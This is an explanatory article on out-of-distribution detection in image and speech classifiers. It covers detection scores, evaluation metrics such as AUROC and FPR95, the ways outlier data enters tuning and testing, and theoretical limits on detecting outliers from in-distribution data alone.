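# Out-of-distribution detection with and without labelled outliers, and the problem of testing on synthetic perturbations

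## What an out-of-distribution detector does and where outlier data can enter

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that are unlike a model's training data. High accuracy on examples similar to the training data is little evidence of how the model will perform on other inputs. A detector is an additional step, often only a few lines of arithmetic, that checks each input and either accepts the model's prediction or flags the input for safer handling, such as human review.

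Training examples come from some probability distribution, such as the photographs that customers of a pet insurer might upload. A new input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from that same distribution. If it comes from a different one, it is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier.

### From the aeroplane to the decision

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that receives a photograph of an aeroplane. The network has two outputs, so it will answer "cat" or "dog" whatever the photograph shows. It first computes a raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. If the logits are a for cat and b for dog, the probability of "cat" is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). Logits of 3 and 0 give "cat" a probability of 0.95, and logits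 of 0.4 and 0 give it 0.60.

The simplest detector uses the larger of the two probabilities as its detection score, which should be higher for inputs that look in-distribution. If the developer sets a threshold of 0.8, a clear photograph of a cat that scores 0.95 passes. If the aeroplane scores 0.60, the detector flags it instead of showing the user the label "cat". Other detectors replace the softmax probability with the distance between the image's features (the network's internal representation of it) and those of the training images. Both kinds are post-hoc methods, because they compute a score from a finished model without retraining it. The aeroplane is not guaranteed to score low. Li and colleagues point out that it may have the same features that separate cats from dogs, in which case the network can mislabel it with high confidence.

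The aeroplane differs from the training data in what it shows. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. In a semantic shift, the labels change, P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), for example because a class appears that the model never learned. In a covariate shift, the appearance changes, P(X) ≠ P′(X), but the correct labels stay the same, as when a photo of a cat is blurred or comes from a different camera. Most detection research aims at semantic shift, on the reasoning that a good classifier should cope with the blurred cat. The survey allows exceptions, such as a medical classifier that should decline any image that deviates from its training distribution. Whether the blurred cat should be flagged therefore depends on the application, and a test that counts every blurred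 cat as an outlier is built on the assumption that it should.

Outliers also differ in how hard they are to detect. For the cat-and-dog model, a wolf would be a near outlier and the aeroplane a far one. Benchmarks set the boundary between near and far by convention, since no formula fixes it. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) uses the grouping from OpenOOD, a standard suite of test datasets. For a classifier of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, OpenOOD counts CIFAR-10 (similar photographs in ten other classes) as near. It counts handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far.

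Out-of-distribution detection resembles two older tasks, anomaly detection and one-class classification. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group, so it doesn't need to tell cats from dogs. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that its training data may already contain some anomalies. Its targets can also be rare members of the training distribution, such as a hairless cat. One-class classification is the limiting case in which the training data has a single class. Out-of-distribution detection usually starts from several classes and requires the classifier to keep classifying them accurately.

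The deep-learning version of the problem dates from 2016. In June, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) included distributional change among its problems. It proposed that a model should often perform well on a new distribution, and that there should be some signal when it performs badly. One example was a speech recogniser that learns from clean recordings and then makes confident mistakes on noisy ones. In October, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the softmax score of the aeroplane example, along with a set of tests. The softmax probability alone is a poor measure of confidence. In the paper, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Even so, a randomly chosen real digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise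 image about 90% of the time.

### AUROC and FPR95

That 90% is an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs a detector accepts against the share of outliers it accepts, as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random outlier, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose four ID photographs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four outliers score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. (These scores cannot be the larger of two softmax probabilities, which is always at least 0.5.) There are sixteen ways to pair an ID photograph with an outlier. The top three photographs each score higher than all four outliers, which gives twelve pairs in the right order. The photograph at 0.4 scores higher than only the outliers at 0.3 and 0.2, which adds two more. Fourteen of the sixteen pairs are in the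 right order, so the AUROC is 0.875.

AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but a deployed detector needs one. FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is just low enough to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only four ID photographs, the detector has to accept all four to reach 95%. That lowers the threshold to 0.4, so the detector also accepts the outliers at 0.6 and 0.5, and its FPR95 is 50% even though its AUROC looks respectable.

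Papers also define FPR95 in opposite ways. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, use the definition above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the small case, catching all four outliers means flagging everything that scores 0.6 or below, which includes one in four ID photographs. The same detector therefore has an FPR95 of 25% under this definition, so figures from the two conventions are not directly comparable.

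Hendrycks and Gimpel observe that AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, but they warn that it is a poor fit when one class is much rarer than the other. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs flags 50 of every 1,000 ID photographs, even if there are no outliers to detect.

### Four ways in

The softmax baseline needs no outliers until the test. Many of its successors do, and outlier data can reach a detector at four points.

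Outlier data can shape the model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to give uncertain predictions on a large collection of outliers, a technique they named outlier exposure.

Outlier data can be used to choose the detector's settings without changing the network's weights. Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN, has two settings: a temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax, and the size ε of a small change to the input. For each outlier dataset in their test, they chose among ten temperatures and 21 sizes using 1,000 images from that same dataset.

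Outlier data can also enter a third way, through the threshold. This is avoidable, since a developer can set the threshold from ID data alone by accepting 95% of held-out cats and dogs. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, instead set the threshold for each softmax-type method to best separate the ID data from one outlier dataset, then measured the method's accuracy on a different one.

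The last way outlier data can enter is when researchers choose a method after seeing test results. A researcher might try twenty scores on the cat-and-dog model, compare their AUROCs on aeroplanes and publish the best. The aeroplane results then determine which score is published, even though none of the twenty was constructed using aeroplanes. Lee and Kang borrow the term "oracle selection" from a neighbouring field for any choice that uses the test data. This route is the hardest for outsiders to spot because nothing in a description of the winning method shows it. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also mentions earlier studies that occasionally tuned openly on test samples.

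### A scale of access to outliers

Two detectors may have the same AUROC even though one used no outlier data and the other used the same kind of outliers that the test contains. Detectors can be placed on a scale between these two extremes.

| Access | What the developer has | For the cat-and-dog model |
|---|---|---|
| None | ID data only | Cats and dogs |
| Synthetic outliers | Artificial examples in place of real outliers | Images of random noise, or dogs with altered pixels |
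| Unlabelled wild data | Inputs from deployment, ID and outliers mixed | Last month's uploads, unsorted |
| Validation outliers | Known outliers, for tuning only | A few hundred photographs of cars |
| Auxiliary outliers unlike the test outliers | Known outliers, for training | A million web photographs without cats, dogs or aeroplanes |
| Outliers from the test distribution | Known outliers of the kind in the test | Aeroplanes |

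A labelled outlier is an example that the developer knows to be an outlier; the label doesn't have to say what the example is. The last three rows all require such labels. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls its auxiliary outliers "unlabeled", meaning that they carry none of the classifier's class labels, but they are still labelled outliers in the sense used here because someone had to know that they were outliers.

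The scale roughly ranks kinds of data by how much a developer must know in advance, but it is a poor guide to how useful each kind will be. Wild data ranks low because it is unlabelled, yet it comes from deployment, so it can match the outliers a system will meet better than any curated collection. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for training on wild data. *LoD* (2025), which presents a later method of the same type, argues for wild data over auxiliary outliers because a collected set may not match the real outliers and takes labour to collect.

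"Unlike the test outliers" can also mean several things. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets from their auxiliary data. *Exploiting Local Flatness* is stricter and requires that its validation outliers share no class with the test outliers. The time-series benchmark separates outliers by difficulty, so a test on near outliers must use auxiliary outliers from the far group, and vice versa. The strictness matters because results can differ greatly between the scale's last row and the rows above it. When Lee and Kang fitted a linear detector to a network's full set of features on CIFAR-100, leaving the tested outlier dataset out of the fit lowered the AUROC by almost 20 points (out of 100).

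### Four things called perturbation

Noise, blur and other small changes to an input are common in this literature, where they serve four different roles. Saying that a method "uses only perturbations" tells the reader little without specifying which role.

In ODIN the perturbation is part of the score. The detector replaces every input x with x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)), where S is the top softmax probability. This moves each pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the network's confidence. Confidence tends to rise more for ID images than for outliers, which widens the gap between their scores. The perturbation can be computed without outliers, but Liang and colleagues used test outliers to choose ε, so ODIN as they tested it belongs in the last row of the scale. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) keeps the perturbation but chooses ε without outliers.

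Altered images can also stand in for outliers during tuning. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tested this with adversarial examples, which are ID images plus ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)), where L is the classifier's loss on the correct label y. This is nearly ODIN's perturbation with the direction reversed, since it makes the correct label less likely. Here only the stand-in outliers are altered, and after tuning the detector scores unaltered inputs.

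Outlier data can also have a third role, as training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained an extra module to separate clean digits from digits that they had blurred, rotated or covered in noise. Its average AUROC over five kinds of outlier was 100%, against 93% for the softmax score. Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues tried noise-distorted images as the outliers in outlier exposure, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

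Finally, corrupted ID examples can serve as the outliers in a test. Hendrycks and Gimpel did this in 2016 with English speech, adding recorded noise from places such as airports, restaurants and trains. The softmax score separated clean from noisy speech with an AUROC of 98 to 100% for all eight kinds of noise. It reached 85% on Chinese speech, a naturally occurring change of input. A second network in the same paper reached 68 to 94% on the noises and 79% on Chinese, so how easy a corruption is to detect depends on the model as well as on the corruption.

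## Why every detector assumes something about the outliers

A detector built without any outlier data still works better on some outliers than on others. The probability that an input is an outlier depends on how common both outliers and ID data are near it, and ID data carries no information about the outliers.

### The best possible score

Suppose a share π of the inputs that reach a deployed model are ID and the rest are outliers. Let p(x | ID) be the density of the ID data at an input x, meaning how thickly ID inputs cluster around it, and let p(x | OOD) be the same for outliers. Bayes' rule gives the probability that x is ID:

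p(ID | x) = π p(x | ID) / (π p(x | ID) + (1 − π) p(x | OOD))

Dividing the top and bottom by π p(x | ID) leaves

p(ID | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − π) / (π r(x))), where r(x) = p(x | ID) / p(x | OOD).

The probability that an input is ID depends on the input only through the density ratio r(x), and it rises as the ratio rises. The share π changes the probabilities but not their order. An input with a ratio of 0.37 has a 27% chance of being ID if half of all inputs are outliers, and a 97% chance if 1% are. A developer who knows the ratio can therefore rank inputs without knowing how common outliers are, but the ID density alone gives only the ratio's numerator.

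The ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that for any share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, a threshold on the ratio catches the largest possible share of outliers. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that this optimal score does not depend on the classifier's mistakes, so a perfect detector would flag an outlier even if the classifier handled it well. They ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty, using photographs that many people had labelled. The ranking by outlier detection differed largely from the ranking by how well each method located the classifier's avoidable errors.

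### Density as a comparison with noise

A natural way to do without outliers is to estimate the ID density and flag inputs where it is low. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that this amounts to choosing a particular kind of outlier. Scale every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, and let the outliers be uniform noise, so that every possible image is equally likely. Their density is then 1 everywhere. Putting 1 in place of p(x | OOD) in Bayes' rule gives

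p(ID | x) = p(x | ID) / (p(x | ID) + λ), where λ = (1 − π) / π.

The output of the best possible classifier of ID data against uniform noise rises whenever p(x | ID) rises, so the classifier ranks images in the same order as ID density does. The two therefore have the same AUROC and FPR95 on any outliers.

Nearly every image of uniform noise looks like television static. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that a classifier trained to tell photographs from static is unlikely to learn much about photographs of other things. They also warn that the equivalence holds for ideal solutions, which a real model may approach extremely slowly. In practice, an estimated density also depends on the design of the network that estimates it.

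Density is the best score when outliers are uniform, but it can also be the best score when they are not. Järve and colleagues show that density is optimal whenever the ratio of ID density to outlier density is an increasing function of the ID density. Under this condition, two inputs with the same ID density must also have the same outlier density.

We can also start from a score and find the outliers it detects best. If the outliers have a density proportional to p(x | ID) / s(x) for some positive score s(x), the density ratio is proportional to s(x), which makes s(x) the best possible score for detecting them. For the cat-and-dog classifier, the softmax score lies between 0.5 and 1, so the matching outliers are also photographs of cats and dogs, but with ambiguous ones up to twice as common, relative to clear ones, as in the ID data. The softmax score is therefore ideal for detecting an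 excess of ambiguous cats and dogs rather than aeroplanes.

### A one-dimensional example

A one-dimensional example shows how much the choice of outliers matters. Let the ID data follow N(0, 1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density falls with distance from 0, so the AUROC of the density score is the probability that a random outlier lies further from 0 than a random ID value.

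| Outliers | AUROC of ID density | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from −20 to 20 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| N(2, 1) | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Bell curve around 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Density is optimal in the first row. For the second row, let X be a random ID value and Y a random outlier. Y is further from 0 than X when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.9214, so the AUROC is 0.9214² + 0.0786², or about 0.86.

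The density ratio for the second row is e^(2 − 2x), which falls as x increases. The best score therefore ranks inputs with lower x as more likely to be ID, and its AUROC is the probability that Y is greater than X, 0.92. The density score ranks inputs on the far left differently. At x = −3 the ID density is only 0.004, so the density score marks the input as a likely outlier. But outliers centred on 2 are far rarer there than ID inputs, and the ratio is almost 3,000. At x = 1.5 the ID density is about thirty times higher than at x = −3, but the ratio is only 0.37.

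In the third row, nearly all the outliers lie where the ID density is highest, so the density score puts almost every pair in the wrong order. Reversing the score gives 0.94. The ID distribution is the same in all three rows, so a developer could not learn which score to use by collecting more ID data.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Density has a second weakness as a score, which Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, set out. It changes when the same inputs are described by different numbers. If a function f stretches the number line around x, it spreads nearby points apart and lowers the density there. The new density equals the old one divided by the slope of f at x. (With several dimensions, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant takes the place of the slope.)

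For the N(0, 1) data, suppose f replaces each value with the share of ID data below it. The value 0 becomes 0.5, and 2 becomes 0.977. No information is lost, because each new value corresponds to exactly one old value. But the ID data is now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every input in that range has the same density score of 1, and the AUROC is 0.5 against any outliers there.

The density ratio doesn't change, because changing coordinates divides the outlier density and the ID density at each point by the same slope, which cancels. A detector that used the ratio would make the same decisions in either set of coordinates.

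Le Lan and Dinh also prove that it doesn't help to fix the ID distribution in advance, for example by training a network whose features follow a standard normal distribution. In two or more dimensions, for any two points, there is a change of coordinates that swaps their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

A density score in any set of coordinates amounts to a comparison with outliers that are uniform in those coordinates. Moving from pixels to a network's features therefore changes the assumed outliers. Järve and colleagues suggest that there may always be a change of coordinates that makes the real outliers uniform. Le Lan and Dinh show how to construct such a change when the outliers' density is positive throughout a convex region (a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points). But the developer would have to know the outlier distribution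 to construct it.

### What an algorithm can learn from ID data

So far the outliers have come from one distribution at a time. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether an algorithm trained only on ID data can handle a collection of possible pairs, each made up of an ID distribution and an outlier distribution. The algorithm is given the collection and n labelled ID examples, but not which pair it faces.

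Detection is learnable for the collection if the algorithm's expected error is within a margin ε(n) of the error of the best detector available to it. The margin must be the same for every pair and shrink to zero as n grows. Fang and colleagues also give a version that uses AUROC instead of error.

If the collection contains every possible pair, detection is not learnable, apart from trivial cases, because ID data and outliers can overlap. Suppose that some blurry photographs could equally show a dog, which is ID, or a wolf, which is an outlier. The best detector accepts these photographs if wolves are rare and flags them if wolves are common. The ID training data is the same in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same detector, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

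AUROC doesn't depend on how common outliers are, but learning under AUROC also fails. The second and third rows of the one-dimensional example require different rankings, and an algorithm trained only on draws from N(0, 1) cannot determine which ranking is correct.

Fang and colleagues show that even when the two distributions never overlap, detection is not learnable for standard neural networks of any fixed size unless the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but a 32 by 32 pixel colour image with 256 levels per colour can take about 10^7398 forms, too many for a guarantee based on finiteness to be useful.

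The same paper gives conditions under which learning is possible:

- If the collection has only finitely many ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single detector can come close to the lowest possible error on the ID data and on every outlier distribution paired with it.
- Detection is also learnable if the combined ID and outlier data is spread fairly evenly over a limited region, and the algorithm chooses from a class of detectors of limited complexity that contains a perfect one for every pair.
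- A gap of fixed size between ID data and outliers makes learning possible when the input space is bounded and closed. A detector based on distance to the nearest training examples then works.

Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". They leave open whether detecting near outliers is feasible.

### A weaker kind of guarantee

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that this definition is demanding because it requires a uniform guarantee. For a given accuracy, one sample size must be enough for every pair in the collection. Under a non-uniform guarantee, the algorithm must still reach the required accuracy on every pair, but the number of examples it needs can differ from pair to pair, with no upper limit across the collection. The algorithm itself determines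 when to stop drawing examples.

Suppose that every outlier lies more than a known distance τ from all ID data. The algorithm can draw a ball of radius τ around each ID example and accept only inputs that fall inside a ball. It never accepts an outlier, so its only mistakes are rejecting ID inputs that no ball covers. If the ID data forms ten tight clusters, a modest sample will cover nearly all of it, but a million clusters would need a much larger sample. No single sample size is enough for every ID distribution, but for any particular distribution, a large enough sample will cover nearly all the ID data.

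Garov and Chaudhuri's results for different assumptions are as follows.

| Assumption | Sample size can vary by pair | One sample size for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ID data and outliers do not overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap of known size separates them | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and either the ID or the outlier density is smooth to a known degree | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum width |
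| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex ID region, and ID data with a density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |

The third row is relevant to near outliers because it requires no gap between outliers and ID data. If the outlier density is smooth and equals zero on the ID data, it cannot rise steeply close to that data, so small enough balls around the ID examples will contain very few outliers.

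The result in the first row is stronger than Fang and colleagues' negative result for data that doesn't overlap, and its proof disproves one of their conjectures. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share α of inputs are outliers, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) on every such pair. With 10% outliers, this bound is 9%. A detector that accepts everything has an error of 10%, so without further assumptions an algorithm can guarantee an improvement of at most one percentage point.

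The weaker guarantee makes detection learnable in more cases, but it still requires assumptions. The developer has to know the size of the gap or the degree of smoothness beforehand, and cannot confirm from ID data alone where the outliers lie.

### How far the argument from blind spots goes

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that even a detector with perfect knowledge of the ID distribution can fail to distinguish some outliers from ID data. Most scores give the same value to many different inputs, so one can construct outliers by moving probability among inputs with equal scores. The scores of these outliers have exactly the same distribution as those of the ID data, so the AUROC is 0.5.

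Their example uses points on a plane that follow a bell curve in both directions, so the ID density depends only on a point's distance from the centre. Reflecting every point in the upper-left and lower-right quarters across the horizontal axis puts all the points in the other two quarters, at the same distances from the centre as before. A density score therefore can't be used to distinguish the new distribution from the original. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates the result for any single statistic and constructs two such outlier distributions at once.

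This proves that every score misses some outliers, but not that any particular outliers are undetectable. A score based on which quarter a point is in reaches an AUROC of 0.75 on the reflected points, the best possible for that pair. Zhang and colleagues built these outliers to make the density score fail, and the proof doesn't show that a deployed system will encounter anything like them.

The paper's second argument is less secure. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 can give higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. One explanation, the typical set hypothesis, is that house numbers do lie in a region of high density, but the region is so small that samples almost never come from it. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the models misestimate the density. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution,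 so house numbers should have zero density under it and a perfect model would detect every one.

They support this by showing how small the mistake could be. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID inputs and 10,000 possible outliers. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability from the ID inputs to the outliers gives each outlier a probability of 1 in a million, and each ID input slightly less. Every outlier scores higher than every ID input, so the AUROC is 0. Yet the average log-probability of the ID data, the usual measure of such a model, falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255.

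Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain why this tends to happen with simple outliers. Simple images vary in fewer directions, so a model can assign them high density in a region so thin that it contains almost no probability.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that, oddly, a wrong model can beat a perfect one when distributions overlap. In the one-dimensional example, the true ID density has an AUROC of 0.86 against outliers from N(2, 1). A badly wrong model that centres the ID data on −10 ranks inputs by how low they are and reaches 0.92. This is expected from the density ratio when distributions overlap, although Zhang and colleagues count it as a reason to doubt that house numbers overlap with CIFAR-10.

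Their case assumes that the two distributions don't overlap, which they acknowledge is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh object that even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make both densities positive everywhere. The true density of house-number images would still be tiny in pixel space, so such noise doesn't explain why models rank them so high. But it does undermine the claim that a perfect model must succeed, because a change of coordinates can make a tiny positive density large, though it can't change a density of exactly zero. Estimation error therefore plausibly explains the house-number result, but better density estimates would not make density a reliable score for outliers in general.

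### What the theory means for practice

These theorems concern guarantees over large collections of outliers, including ones constructed to defeat a given score, so none of them shows that detectors fail on the outliers a particular system will meet. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happens to have convenient properties, such as clear separation. This explanation is consistent with both high test scores and the impossibility results, but it gives no reason to expect the same performance on outliers without those properties.

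A threshold set from held-out ID data controls false alarms as long as the ID data stays the same, but it doesn't control the share of outliers that go undetected. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that nobody can control that share without assumptions about how the outliers relate to the ID data.

Unlabelled data from deployment is of limited help because it doesn't show whether outliers have become more common or ordinary inputs have changed. If the share of low-scoring photographs at the pet insurer rises from 5% to 15%, there may be more outliers, or customers may have started sending darker pictures of their cats. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses this ambiguity to prove an impossibility result for recalibrating a detector without labels.

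Real outliers help because they carry information about the ratio's denominator, although outlier exposure produces a score that also depends on the classifier's confidence. How much they help depends on whether they resemble the outliers the system later encounters. Li and colleagues tested this with a detector that measures distance in a network's feature space. Using test outliers to choose how many directions in that space to keep raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But when they selected the directions that worked best for one set of outliers, the detector became worse at recognising others.

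## Detectors built from in-distribution data alone

A developer without example outliers can build a detector from the classifier's outputs, its internal features, or a separate model of the ID density. Each of these detectors measures a property that outliers often have, such as an uncertain prediction or unusual features, so it misses outliers that lack the property and wrongly flags ID inputs that have it.

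### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The detector in the aeroplane example uses the maximum softmax probability,

S(x) = maxₖ exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

where fₖ is the logit for class k. It measures how clearly one class leads the others. A photograph of a cat and a dog together is ID for the pet insurer, but it may score low because both labels fit.

The softmax score detects outliers less well when they are closer to the ID data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label the part of speech of each word in Wall Street Journal articles. The score separated words in these articles from words in tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but the AUROC was only 61% for blog posts, which are closer in style to newspaper text. The network's average top probability on the blog posts was 93%.

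Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 3 and 0 give "cat" a probability of 0.95, and so do logits of 10 and 7. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed a score that keeps the overall size of the logits. It starts from the free energy,

E(x) = −T log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ / T),

where T is a temperature, usually 1. The detection score is −E(x), which is 3.05 for the first pair of logits and 10.05 for the second.

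The energy score can also be interpreted as a density. If p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z, with Z the same for every input, then ranking inputs by −E(x) ranks them by p(x). *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats free energy as a stand-in for −log p(x). But ordinary training does not make this p(x) match the ID density. The usual loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding 7 to both logits for one photograph leaves the loss unchanged and raises the energy score by 7. Salehi and colleagues relay an argument that training tends to lower the energy of ID data, but the loss still doesn't determine whether an aeroplane has higher energy than a cat.

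Li and colleagues tested four output scores on 14 networks that classify ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The outliers were textures, photographs of species from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from classes in the larger ImageNet-21K collection that don't overlap with the 1,000. Averaged over networks and outliers, the softmax score had an FPR95 of 66.5%, and energy, the largest logit and the entropy of the predicted probabilities were also above 60%. A random score would have an FPR95 of 95%, so all four scores do better than chance, but they miss most outliers at the FPR95 threshold.

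Further experiments in the paper show that uncertainty can be high on ID images and low on OOD images. The networks were much less certain about ImageNet photographs containing objects from several classes, although these are ID, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. The networks were as confident about striped textures as about ID images, so every output score performed close to chance. A small network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

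Some researchers therefore measure only epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which model is right given limited data. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, whether or not outliers exist. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian final layer, which keeps a distribution over its weights, to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more ID data, the distribution narrowed and outlier detection worsened towards the level of a single ordinary model. They tested only one approximation on fixed features, so the result does not rule out that Bayesian methods help when data is scarce.

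### Distance in feature space

Feature-based detectors compare an input's features z, usually taken from the layer just before the logits, with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis detector computes the mean feature vector μₖ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around their class means and in which directions. Its score is

S(x) = −minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

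Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks distances in directions where ID features vary widely and stretches them where ID features vary little. Suppose the features have two independent directions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 10 units from the class mean in the first direction has a squared distance of 1, while an input 10 units away in the second has a squared distance of 100. The average for ID inputs is 2, so the first input looks more typical than an average ID image. The detector will miss outliers that differ from ID data mainly in such high-variance directions. (The original version, from 2018, also combined several layers and altered the input, with settings that its developers tuned.)

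The Mahalanobis score works best if each class forms a single cluster shaped like a bell curve. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this assumption. The method scales every feature vector to length 1 and uses the distance to the k-th nearest training example,

S(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

If k is 50, an input scores well when at least 50 training images lie close to it. A rare but legitimate photograph, such as one of a hairless cat, can score badly because it has few close neighbours, while a wolf can score well if the network gives it almost the same features as a dog.

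For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the nearest-neighbour score is really a comparison of angles. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, built angles into the classifier itself. Their final layer computes the cosine between the features f and a weight vector wₖ for each class:

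cos θₖ = wₖ · f / (‖wₖ‖ ‖f‖).

The class probabilities are the softmax of s cos θₖ, where the network computes the positive scale s from the same features. The detection score is the largest cosine, without the scale. When s is small, an ambiguous photograph can have nearly equal class probabilities and still have a high detection score. This partly separates uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether the input is ID. The cosine measures only alignment with a known class, so the detector will accept an outlier whose features point in the same direction as those of dogs.

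The method has no settings that need outliers, but the network must be trained with the new final layer. On CIFAR-100, Techapanurak and colleagues found that this lowered one network's classification accuracy from 81.0% to 78.5%. They suggest keeping the ordinary network for classification and using the one with the new layer only for detection. Their method outperformed ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector by a large margin when those detectors were tuned on one outlier dataset and tested on others. They also found that some widely used test images had a black border two pixels wide, which could make those outliers easier to detect, and removed it for their main results.

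### What an oracle finds in the features

A feature-based detector can fail because the features carry no information about the outliers or because the detector uses that information badly. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of ID images and outliers, then tested it on new images from the same datasets. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector would not have the outliers to train on.

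A network won't necessarily learn features that its training task doesn't need. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537 on dogs. On ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect with the largest network they tested, DINOv2 ViT-G, which was trained on internet-scale data.

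They treat this shortfall as a limit on any feature-based method, but a linear classifier strictly limits only linear detectors. A nearest-neighbour score can follow curved boundaries, so it might use information that the oracle misses. The oracle can also be too optimistic, because it may learn to recognise the particular dataset rather than anything new about its contents. Lee and Kang's results suggest that this matters, since they found a drop of almost 20 points when they held out the tested dataset.

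Most detectors fall well short of the oracle, and the gain of more than 10 points from using outliers to choose feature directions helps to explain why. Li and colleagues took the main directions of variation in the combined ID and outlier features and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number worked best for those outliers. For the vision transformers (ViTs), a common type of image network, this accounted for nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the oracle. The features contained the useful information, but the many irrelevant directions obscured it.

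Without outliers, a developer doesn't know which directions to keep. The 32 directions that suited ImageNet-OOD made one of the transformers worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist images. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which choose or reweight directions using only ID data, improved detection little or not at all on the transformers. Adding the softmax and Mahalanobis scores helped on textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on the other outliers.

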